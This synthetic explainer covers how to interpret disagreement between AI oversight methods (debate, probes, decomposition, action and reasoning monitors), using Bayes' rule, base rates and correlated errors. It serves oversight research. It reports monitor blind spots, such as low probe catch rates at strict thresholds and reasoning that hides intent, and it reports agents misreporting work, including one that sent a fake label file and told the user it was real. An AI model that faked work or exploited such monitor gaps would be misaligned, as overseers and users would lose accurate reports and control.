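# Responding to disagreement between AI oversight methods on the same output

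## What are the oversight methods, and what counts as disagreement between them?

AI oversight means judging whether what an AI system writes or does is acceptable, ideally before anyone relies on it. Reading the output is often not enough. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that even an expert would find the full output of an autonomous AI agent very difficult to judge directly. Researchers have therefore devised procedures, called *oversight methods*, that reach a judgement by other means. Two methods can reach opposite judgements about the same output.

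Suppose an engineering firm asks a language model whether a valve in a chemical plant can run at a higher pressure. The model runs simulations and writes a forty-page analysis concluding that it can. In a debate, a second model criticizes the analysis, the first defends it, and a judge who reads the exchange finds the analysis correct. Meanwhile a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations as it writes, gives a score above its alarm threshold. The debate has passed the output and the probe has flagged it. Each method's *verdict* is either flag or pass. A *disagreement* occurs when at least one method flags an output and at least one passes it. The *verdict pattern* is the full combination of verdicts, here "probe flags, debate passes". Three methods can produce eight patterns, six of which are disagreements.

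### How each method reaches a judgement

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The idea is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, so a judge who could not have produced the answer may still see which side is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which two copies of one model defended opposite statements for three turns each, at most 100 words a turn, and the judge then picked a statement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a looser format, in which a proposer writes a solution and a critic is free to agree or disagree with it. In both, the judge assesses correctness and sees the question, the candidate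 answers and the arguments, but not the model's inner workings.

How far to trust that verdict depends a good deal on the judge. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when they heard a single advocate. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%. Elasky and colleagues found gains in three of five pairings of models, the ones where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checked the critic's objections. Because a debater might win by being persuasive rather than correct, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had the models look together for the crux of their dispute. Judges then chose correctly 62.1% of the time, against 49.2% with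 ordinary debate.

Decomposition replaces one hard question with several easier ones. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, applied it to rumours from Twitter. A language model splits a claim into short statements, each with one piece of information. A checker marks each statement true, false or unverified against the evidence, and a last step combines the marks into a ruling on the whole claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 such statements that found one factual error, so the splitting seems dependable. But decomposition helped Akhter and colleagues only when each statement had its own matched evidence. Giving every statement the same block of evidence often made the final ruling worse than no decomposition. Wrong marks also carry through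 to the final ruling, and a checker that answers "unverified" when in doubt does less damage than one that guesses. A verdict from decomposition is therefore a judgement on whether the parts have support and add up to the whole.

An activation probe is a small classifier, sometimes just a logistic regression, that works on a language model's activations instead of text. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on activations from examples with known labels. Because the model computes its activations anyway, running the probe takes very little extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a full language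 model does, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation.

A probe's training labels determine what its verdict is about. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained a probe on 163,016 transcripts labelled for *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, one truthfully and the other as a lie. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure and a reader would have had no way to tell which denial was the lie, but the probe separated the two almost perfectly.

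Text monitors are usually language models that read what another model has written and flag anything suspicious. The main choice is which text to give them. A reasoning monitor reads the chain of thought, the working-out that many models write before they answer or act. A model that intends to cheat often says so there, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) warns that the chain of thought is an incomplete record and can look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays in the activations. An action monitor looks at what the model did. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one used in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and judges whether the user authorised the action. The system removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot use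 them to persuade the classifier. Auto mode, which relies on this classifier, is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring an agent's reasoning was substantially more effective in almost every setting than monitoring its actions and final outputs. But on tasks where agents gamed their scoring, *No One Monitor Fits All* found that the agent's reasoning could mislead the judge. Anthropic treats the two kinds of monitor as complementary, because an agent can issue a harmful command after innocent-looking reasoning, or reveal harmful intent in its reasoning but issue a harmless command. Developers who run both monitors should expect them to disagree in either case.

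### From score to verdict

Most of these methods produce a score first. The verdict comes from comparing the score with a threshold. For a probe, Kramár and colleagues write the rule as

σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X stands for the activations, f for the trained function, b for a constant, σ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ for the threshold. If the inequality holds, the probe flags. Text monitors often give a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and a debate judge can report confidence on the same scale. With decomposition the threshold is a rule about how many unsupported parts are too many.

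Whether two methods disagree can depend on the threshold τ. Suppose the valve analysis scores 0.62 on the probe. With τ at 0.60, the probe flags the analysis and disagrees with the debate. With τ at 0.65, the probe passes it and the two methods agree. This can affect many outputs, not just a few borderline ones. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan et al., 2026) tested probes on agents that misreport their own work. One probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of honest ones, but only 18.9% at a threshold that raised them on 1%. The choice between these thresholds therefore changed the verdict on about 38 of every 100 deceptive cases. If a second method had passed all of those cases, the probe would have disagreed with it at the first threshold and agreed at the second.

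That probe had an AUROC of 0.979, close to the maximum of 1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. It averages over every threshold, including many that no one would use, whereas an alarm with few false positives depends on the handful of good cases with the highest scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a starker example in which a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

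The usual way to set a threshold is to score a set of outputs known to be good and put the threshold above nearly all of their scores. If the threshold is the highest score among m good outputs, it will flag more than 5% of good outputs only if all m came from the lowest-scoring 95%, which has probability 0.95 to the power m. Keeping that probability below 5% requires at least 59 good outputs. These must also resemble the good outputs the method will score in use. In Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0%. The false alarm rate also applies to each check separately, so an agent that faces ten independent checks at 5% each has a 40% chance of setting off at least one alarm while doing nothing wrong.

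### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A *bad output* is wrong, deceptive or harmful in a way the oversight is meant to catch. The table gives invented figures for one method applied to 1,000 outputs.

| | Output is bad | Output is good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method flags | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Method passes | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad, 20 of 1,000, or 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs that the method flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of good outputs that it flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. The *predictive value* of a flag is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, 16 of 65, or about 25%. It is low mainly because bad outputs are rare. With two methods, each verdict pattern has its own row in the table and its own predictive value.

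Reducing a monitor's false positives can increase its misses. The action monitor in Claude Code has a fast filter, told to err towards blocking, and a slower review of whatever the filter blocks. On its own, the filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary commands and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones in a set that Anthropic collected from real sessions. Adding the review cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That set held only 52 dangerous commands, so the 17% is a rough figure.

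Papers do not all use these words the same way. Elasky and colleagues call it a "false positive" when a judge endorses a wrong answer, which is a miss in the terms above.

### Contradiction and mismatch

Some disagreements are *contradictions*, in which two answers to the same question conflict and at least one must be wrong. For example, one debate judge may find the valve analysis correct while another finds it incorrect. Other disagreements are *mismatches*, in which the methods answer different questions and may both be right.

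The most common mismatch is between correctness and honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measure accuracy by comparing a model's beliefs with the truth, and honesty by comparing its statements with its beliefs. A model with a false belief can therefore be honest and wrong, in which case a sound debate would flag the output and a sound honesty probe would pass it. A model can also be dishonest and right. Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, even if it is objectively true.

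So the debate and the probe may both be right about the valve. Perhaps the model wrote that it had simulated three temperatures when it had simulated two, but its conclusion still holds. Zhang and colleagues observed something similar. They asked agents to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend, but the label file was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another created a text file with the original file's name, sent it, and told the user that the printable label was on its way. The second agent scored higher for task completion. A check on honesty would have flagged it, and re-scoring the task would not have explained why.

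A quick test for a mismatch is whether both verdicts could be right. A mismatch can still be harmful. If the oversight is meant to catch deception, an analysis that contains an invented simulation is a bad output even if its conclusion is sound. One of the verdicts may also still be wrong, for example because the probe raised a false alarm.

The test requires knowing what each method measures, and a method's name is a poor guide to that. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that some probes presented as deception detectors had in effect been trained as lie detectors. In *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026), a probe could tell perfectly whether an agent had encountered an attack, but was far worse at telling which of the attacked agents would go on to do something unsafe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case where the training data cannot separate two targets. If every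 training example shows a model giving its prescribed answer, and that answer is also true, then a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer are the same probe. Which of the two it learned matters only when the prescribed answer is false, as when a model is instructed to lie. If that probe then appears to contradict a debate, the two methods may be measuring different things without anyone having noticed.

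### When nobody has the answer

Some disagreements are easy to settle. The programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used come with tests, so running a program shows whether it is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is about work that has no such test, which it calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for a good result, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts disagree about such questions, and a model trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers overlook. Decomposition does not fully solve the problem, because some parts of the task will require the same kind of judgement.

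Some outputs are too broad for any single expert to verify in full. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses this problem. Honesty is also hard to verify, because whether a denial is a lie depends on what the model believes, and finding that out can take careful questioning or knowledge of its training data.

In all these cases, the overseer can count how many outputs were flagged or passed (the rows of the table) but doesn't know which ones were bad (the columns). The overseer therefore has to estimate sensitivity and predictive value from other cases, where the answer was available, and hope that the estimates carry over. Disagreement between methods is then one of the few visible signs that a method may have gone wrong.

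The firm with the disputed valve analysis can respond in four ways, alone or in combination. *Further checks* means running more automated methods on the output, as Kramár and colleagues do when they send a prompt to a language model only if its probe score falls between two thresholds. *Human audit* means having a person review that one output, with or without AI assistance. For example, Claude Code turns to its user after its monitor has blocked an agent three times in a row or twenty times in total. *Abstention* means withholding the output or the verdict instead of acting on a guess. *Restricted use* means using the output only in ways that limit the harm or let it be reversed if the output is bad, such as trying the higher pressure on a test rig before changing anything at the plant.

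## How much does a disagreement say about whether the output is bad?

The best of these responses to the valve analysis depends on how likely the analysis is to be bad, given that the probe flagged it and the debate passed it. This probability, called the predictive value of the verdict pattern, depends on how accurate the methods are, whether they tend to make mistakes on the same outputs, and, very heavily, how rare bad outputs are.

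### Bayes' rule for verdict patterns

Let π be the base rate and v a verdict pattern. Write P(v | bad) for the share of bad outputs that show this pattern and P(v | good) for the share of good outputs that show it. Among all outputs, a share π × P(v | bad) are bad and show the pattern, while a share (1 − π) × P(v | good) are good and show it. Dividing the bad ones by the total gives the predictive value:

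P(bad | v) = π P(v | bad) / [π P(v | bad) + (1 − π) P(v | good)]

This is Bayes' theorem. It is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of bad outputs for each good one. A base rate of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999. In this form

odds after the verdicts = odds before × P(v | bad) / P(v | good)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio* of the pattern. A pattern with a ratio above 1 is more common among bad outputs than among good ones, so seeing it raises the odds that the output is bad. A ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A disagreement is therefore a warning only if its ratio is above 1.

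For a flag from a single method, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. With two methods one also has to know how often their verdicts coincide. The simplest assumption is that errors are independent: among bad outputs, A's missing one has no bearing on whether B misses it, and the same goes for false alarms among good outputs. The ratios of the separate verdicts then multiply. *Bayes' Theorem under Conditional Independence* (2020) extends the theorem to several medical tests on this assumption. If the methods have sensitivities s_A and s_B and false-positive rates f_A and f_B, they disagree on

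s_A(1 − s_B) + (1 − s_A)s_B of the bad outputs, and

f_A(1 − f_B) + (1 − f_A)f_B of the good ones.

### A million outputs

Suppose a developer runs methods A and B on a million outputs, 1,000 of them bad. A flags 80% of the bad outputs and 2% of the good ones. B flags 70% of the bad outputs and 1% of the good ones. If their errors are independent, the verdicts are as follows.

| Verdicts | Bad | Good | Total | Share bad | Likelihood ratio |
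|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 560 | 200 | 760 | 74% | 2,800 |
| Only A flags | 240 | 19,780 | 20,020 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Only B flags | 140 | 9,790 | 9,930 | 1.4% | 14 |
| Both pass | 60 | 969,230 | 969,290 | 0.006% | 0.06 |

The two middle rows are the disagreements, about 29,950 outputs of which 380, or 1.3%, are bad. Only 0.1% of all outputs are bad, so a disputed output is almost 13 times as likely to be bad as the average output. That is substantial evidence, but how useful it is depends on what the developer has to do next. The disagreements make up 3% of the outputs and contain 38% of the bad ones, so reviewing them would find far more bad outputs than reviewing a random sample of the same size. But a developer who withheld every disputed output would withhold about 78 good ones for each bad one.

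If A is the probe and B the debate, the valve analysis belongs in the row where only A flags, with a 1.2% chance of being bad. The chance is nearly the same in the row where only B flags, because two effects almost cancel in this example. A flag from B is stronger evidence than a flag from A, with a likelihood ratio of 70 against 40, because B raises half as many false alarms. But a pass from A is also stronger evidence than a pass from B, because A misses only 20% of bad outputs. A's pass cuts the odds that the output is bad to about a fifth, while B's pass cuts them to about three tenths.

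Outputs that only A flags and outputs that only B flags need not be equally likely to be bad. If B's false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, 12.5% of the outputs that only B flags would be bad, compared with 1.2% of those that only A flags. The figure for all disagreements would be 1.8%, which describes neither group well. A developer who records that the methods disagreed, but not which one flagged the output, would lose most of the information B's flag provides.

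### The base-rate fallacy

Even if A catches 80% of bad outputs and flags only 2% of good ones, most of its flags can be wrong when bad outputs are rare. Ignoring how rare the bad cases are is the *base-rate fallacy*. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works out its consequences for software that monitors computers for break-ins. The paper starts with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get wrong results far outnumber the sick.

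Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 in every 100,000 records show signs of an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to 2%, even if every intrusion is still caught. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be. Several detectors with published test results had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, and Axelsson expected that security staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

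The same arithmetic applies in tests of AI monitors. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested language models that check whether a paper's citations are real. If 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested monitors that predict from an agent's early steps whether it will go on to do something unethical. At a base rate of 8%, Gemma3-27B missed only 14% of the bad cases, but nearly two thirds of its flags were wrong. GPT-5.4 raised no false alarms but missed 31% of the bad cases. No monitor in the test both caught at least three quarters of the bad cases and was right in at least 70% of its flags.

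Axelsson's conclusion about a single alarm applies only partly to disagreements. Halving the false-positive rates of A and B would roughly double the share of disagreements that are bad, from 1.3% to 2.5%. But if both methods caught 90% of bad outputs, the share would fall to 0.6%, because both methods would flag more of the bad outputs, leaving fewer among the disagreements. So when both methods get better at catching bad outputs, a disagreement between them can become weaker evidence that the output is bad.

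### The same disagreement at different base rates

The table keeps methods A and B the same, so their likelihood ratio stays the same too. It changes only the base rate, which is the share of the outputs they judge that are bad.

| Base rate | Disagreements that are bad | Agreed flags that are bad | Agreed passes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.013% | 2.7% | 0.00006% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 74% | 0.006% |
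| 5% | 40% | 99.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 93% | 99.96% | 5.8% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million outputs give about 29,600 disagreements, of which four are on bad outputs. At 5%, they give about 47,100, of which 19,000 are on bad outputs. An output on which A and B disagree is more likely to be bad than good only if the base rate exceeds 7.2%. In general, a pattern makes an output more likely to be bad than good when its likelihood ratio exceeds the number of good outputs for each bad one. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 that number is 999, and few signals have a likelihood ratio that high. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes the same calculation for COMPAS, a score that estimates whether defendants will commit violent crimes. Its likelihood ratio is about 4.3, so where 17.3% of defendants reoffend violently, 47% of those with a high score do. Where 2% reoffend violently, only 8% of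 those with a high score would.

Public health authorities build this dependence into their testing rules. The World Health Organization wants at least 99% of HIV diagnoses to be correct. *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* (Tippett Barr et al., 2021) reports that modelling showed two positive tests in a row achieve this in countries where at least 5% of adults have HIV. In countries where fewer do, a diagnosis requires three positive tests in a row.

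Some real base rates for AI outputs come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to grade ChatGPT conversations for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, the grader found about 4 with unsafe help involving self-harm, 110 with disallowed sexual content, 259 with false claims of completed work, and 322 with factual claims that the model's own reasoning indicated were untrue. The running example's rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore realistic for at least some kinds of bad output from an ordinary chat product. The figures exclude business customers, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, and agents doing long tasks may well have different rates.

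These rates can also change quickly. Misstatements about what a tool had returned rose from 65 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 207 with GPT-5.4. If A and B had been checking for these misstatements and their accuracy had stayed the same, the share of bad outputs among their disagreements would have risen from 0.8% to 2.6%.

Applying test results to deployment can cause a larger error, because developers often test on prompts that have caused trouble before. On OpenAI's set of such prompts, 21% of GPT-5.4's replies in the harassment category were unsafe, while Williams and colleagues found harassment in 0.06% of replies in ordinary traffic. At those rates, the output would be bad in 77% of A and B's disagreements on the test set and in 0.8% of them in traffic. On a benchmark where half the outputs are bad, the figure would be 93%. A developer who used that benchmark's predictive value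 in deployment, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, would overestimate it by a factor of about 70, even if both methods worked exactly as well as before. Sensitivity and false-positive rate are more likely to carry over, though they can also shift when the outputs change.

Estimating the base rate from the flags themselves is harder than it looks. *HALLMARK*'s checkers and the graders at OpenAI make mistakes, and when bad outputs are rare, false alarms can dominate the count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that with 0.1% of items in violation, a false-positive rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. The usual correction, which goes by the names of Rogan and Gladen, subtracts the expected false alarms and scales up for the misses:

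base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Method B flags 1.069% of the million outputs. The developer can calculate the true base rate of 0.1% from that figure, B's false-positive rate of 1% and its sensitivity of 70%. But if the developer believed the false-positive rate was 0.9%, they would calculate a base rate of 0.24%, and if they believed it was 1.1%, they would get a number below zero. Even a small error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate is enough here to prevent the developer from determining the base rate from B's flags alone.

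### When a disagreement is reassuring

If two methods are judging the same thing, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. The error is a miss if the output is bad and a false alarm if it is good. Disagreement is therefore evidence that the output is bad when misses are more common than false alarms, and evidence that it is good when false alarms are more common. This rule is exact for two equally accurate methods with independent errors, where a disagreement raises the probability that the output is bad only if each method's miss rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

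Two methods that each have a sensitivity of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 would disagree on 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, of bad outputs, and on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of good ones. The likelihood ratio is about 0.21, so a disagreement between them is evidence that the output is good. If 1,000 of a million outputs were bad, a developer who investigated only disagreements would review about 94,900 outputs and find about 20 of the bad ones. Another 980 would be among the roughly 3,480 outputs that both methods flag.

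"Reassuring" here means that a disputed output is less likely to be bad than one that no method has checked (the base rate). It is still far more likely to be bad than an output that both methods pass.

Disagreement between real monitors can be evidence that the output is fine, particularly when someone has set their flagging thresholds low to miss very little. The fast filter in Claude Code has a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Two filters with those rates would disagree on 12% of dangerous commands and 16% of ordinary ones if their errors were independent, so a disagreement would be weak evidence that the command was fine.

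HIV testing has the same structure. Approved rapid tests must detect at least 99% of infections and give false positives for at most 2% of uninfected people. For two tests exactly at those limits, a positive result followed by a negative one is about half as likely in an infected person as in an uninfected one (a likelihood ratio of about 0.5). *Performance of HIV rapid testing algorithm in Nigeria* (Patel, Ikpe and colleagues, 2022) reports on a survey of 204,930 people, 1.4% of whom had HIV. The first test was positive for 5,103 people, 55% of whom were infected. All 5,103 then took a second test, which was negative for 2,217 of them. A third test, used as a tie-breaker, was negative for 96.8% of those 2,217.

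That leaves 72 people, or 3.2%, with a positive tie-breaker. This is more than the 1.4% in the survey as a whole, which seems to contradict the calculation, but many of the 72 could be false positives. At the minimum specificity, the tie-breaker would give about 44 false positives among 2,217 uninfected people. The first test also gave fewer false positives than the rules allow, 1.1% instead of 2%, which raises the expected likelihood ratio of a split result to about 0.9. So the survey doesn't clearly show that a disagreement lowers the chance of infection. More likely, people with a split result had about the same chance of infection as anyone else in the survey, even though they had just tested positive on a good test.

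### When the errors are correlated

It is convenient to assume that the methods err independently, but this is often false. A bad output that fools one method may also fool others, and several methods may flag the same odd but harmless output. Hudak, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests*, account for this by adding a covariance between the tests among diseased people and another among healthy people. For A and B, a covariance of c among bad outputs raises the share that both flag by c and the share that both pass by c, so it lowers the share on which they disagree by 2c. A separate covariance has the same effect among good outputs.

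The covariance follows from the error rates and the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of bad outputs that both methods pass as

m_A m_B + ρ √[m_A(1 − m_A) m_B(1 − m_B)]

where m_A and m_B are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 0.20 and 0.30 and independent errors, the share is 6%. With ρ at 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of language models judging false claims, it is 10.6%. The table shows the running example again, assuming that false alarms have the same correlation, which is a guess.

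| Verdicts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 760, of which 560 bad (74%) | 4,285, of which 606 bad (14%) |
| Disagree | 29,950, of which 380 bad (1.3%) | 22,900, of which 288 bad (1.3%) |
| Both pass | 969,290, of which 60 bad | 972,815, of which 106 bad |

Correlation between the methods barely changes how well a disagreement predicts a bad output, because it removes about a quarter of the disagreements on bad outputs and about a quarter of those on good ones. It does make agreement less reliable. Independent methods would almost never raise a false alarm on the same output, but a modest correlation raises the number of shared false alarms from 200 to nearly 3,700, so a flag the methods agree on goes from probably right to probably wrong. The methods also agree to pass 46 more bad outputs than they would if they were independent.

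The Nigerian survey has a discrepancy of this kind. The testing procedure wrongly diagnosed 158 people. If the tests' errors had been independent and the second and third tests had just met the minimum specificity, the first test's false positives would have led to about 91 wrong diagnoses. The tests may share a weakness, or the second and third may not meet that minimum. Patel and colleagues also point to mistakes by the survey's more than 500 testers, some of whom were using the tests for the first time.

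The two correlations need not be equal. If only the misses were correlated, at 0.25, the share of disagreements where the output is bad would fall to just under 1.0%. If only the false alarms were correlated, also at 0.25, that share would rise to about 1.7%. Correlation can also be negative. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) notes that this is plausible when two tests detect different subgroups of patients. Similarly, a reasoning monitor that catches agents that write down their plans might be negatively correlated with a probe that catches agents that don't. The two would then disagree on many bad outputs, and few bad outputs would get past both.

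A developer can limit the range of possible answers without knowing how the methods' errors are correlated. Two methods cannot share more misses than the one that makes fewer, and the same is true of false alarms. A and B must therefore disagree on between 10% and 50% of bad outputs and between 1% and 3% of good ones. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is bad, between 0.3% and 4.8% of their disagreements are over bad outputs. This range is wide, but even at the top of it, about 95% of disagreements are false alarms.

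## How many errors does disagreement catch in experiments, and how many does it miss?

Based on their error rates alone, the invented methods A and B could disagree on anywhere from 10% to 50% of the bad outputs. Researchers can narrow such a range with experiments in which they already know the right answers, by counting how many errors the methods disagree on and how many they all miss.

In almost all of these experiments, language models or probes on them judge questions from existing test sets. This is much simpler than judging a forty-page valve analysis, so the figures may not hold when a debate and a probe disagree about such an analysis.

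### A second model's reaction to an answer

A language model can be wrong and very confident, in which case its own uncertainty gives no warning. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a second model could provide one. The first model answers a question. The second reads the question and the answer without writing anything, and computes how probable each token of the answer was, given everything before it. Gorbett and Jana combine these probabilities into the *cross-model perplexity*:

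CMP = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the question, yₜ is token number t in an answer of T tokens, and p is the second model's probability for that token. The perplexity is 1 if the second model gives every token a probability of 1, and 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter, as if it faced four equally likely tokens each time. A high perplexity means that the second model would probably have written something else, so perplexity measures the degree of disagreement.

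The experiment used seven models from five families. The largest had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In some pairs, a small model answered and a larger one checked the answer. For example, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters checked one with 0.5 billion. In other pairs, the two models were about the same size but came from different developers.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 model pairs, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. An AUROC of 0.73 means that a random wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a random right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

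The advantage was smaller on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where the figures were 0.62 and 0.58. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's own uncertainty did slightly better than the second model's perplexity, at 0.78 against 0.75.

Gorbett and Jana also tried two other ways of using the second model, on pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. They first had it answer the question itself and checked whether its answer matched the first model's. This had an AUROC of 0.76 on MMLU, about the same as perplexity, and 0.90 on GSM8K, where perplexity reached only 0.62. It takes more compute, because the second model has to write out its own solution. They also asked the second model directly whether the first model's answer was true, which was hardly better than guessing on MMLU (0.52). With these small models, comparing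 answers was therefore more informative than asking for a verdict.

The second model's perplexity works as a warning only if that model does not make the same mistake as the first. In one MMLU pairing, when only the first model was wrong, perplexity was nine times its average in all other cases, including those where both were wrong. When a Qwen model checked a Mistral model of nearly equal accuracy on trivia questions, the AUROC fell to 0.42, meaning that right answers tended to have higher perplexity than wrong ones.

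### Split votes among nine judges

The votes that Kohli (2026) collected for *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* can be used to calculate how many errors a particular rule would catch, which cannot be calculated from an AUROC alone. Nine language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

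The majority of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. The other eight votes added almost nothing, because the models tended to err on the same pairs. Kohli expresses this as an *effective number of votes*, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / [1 + (n − 1)φ]

where n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0, nine judges count as nine, and with φ at 1 they count as one. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

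At least one judge dissented on 681 of the 1,000 pairs, and the majority was right on 63.1% of those. The judges were unanimous on the other 319 and right on 90.9% of them. The majority therefore made about 251 errors on split votes and 29 on unanimous ones. The table, calculated from Kohli's accuracy figures for each kind of split, shows what would happen if a developer flagged only votes with a certain number of dissenters.

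| Flag the pair if | Pairs flagged | Errors caught | Share of flagged pairs that are errors | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any judge dissents | 681 (68%) | 251 of 280 (90%) | 37% | 1.5 |
| At least two dissent | 503 (50%) | 213 of 280 (76%) | 42% | 1.9 |
| At least three dissent | 344 (34%) | 157 of 280 (56%) | 46% | 2.2 |

The rule catches 90% of errors, but it flags 68% of all cases, and a random sample of that size would catch 68% of the errors. A split vote is only 1.5 times as likely when the majority is wrong as when it is right (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). If the majority were wrong in 1 in 1,000 cases, instead of the 28% in this test, the same ratio would mean that it was wrong in only about 0.15% of split votes.

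Unanimity was also much weaker evidence of correctness than it appears. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculated would be wrong if the judges had erred independently.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of them and split between the two wrong labels on the other 22, so disagreement signaled an error on those 22 even though no judge had the right answer. This can happen only when there is more than one wrong label, so methods that can only flag or pass an output always agree when they are all wrong.

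Some of the 280 errors may only be disputes about language. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the pairs from those on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong came from that third. But ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation between the judges. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people gave the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. On the full set they were worth 2.2, which fell to 1.9 when the models reasoned step by step. They were worth 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two AI replies, a task closer to real oversight.

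### Errors that both methods pass

Gorbett and colleagues studied shared errors more directly. They had fifteen language models, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five datasets. For every claim, they took a text verdict from each model, based on the probability of it answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and a second verdict from a linear probe on the model's activations. They then compared the models in pairs.

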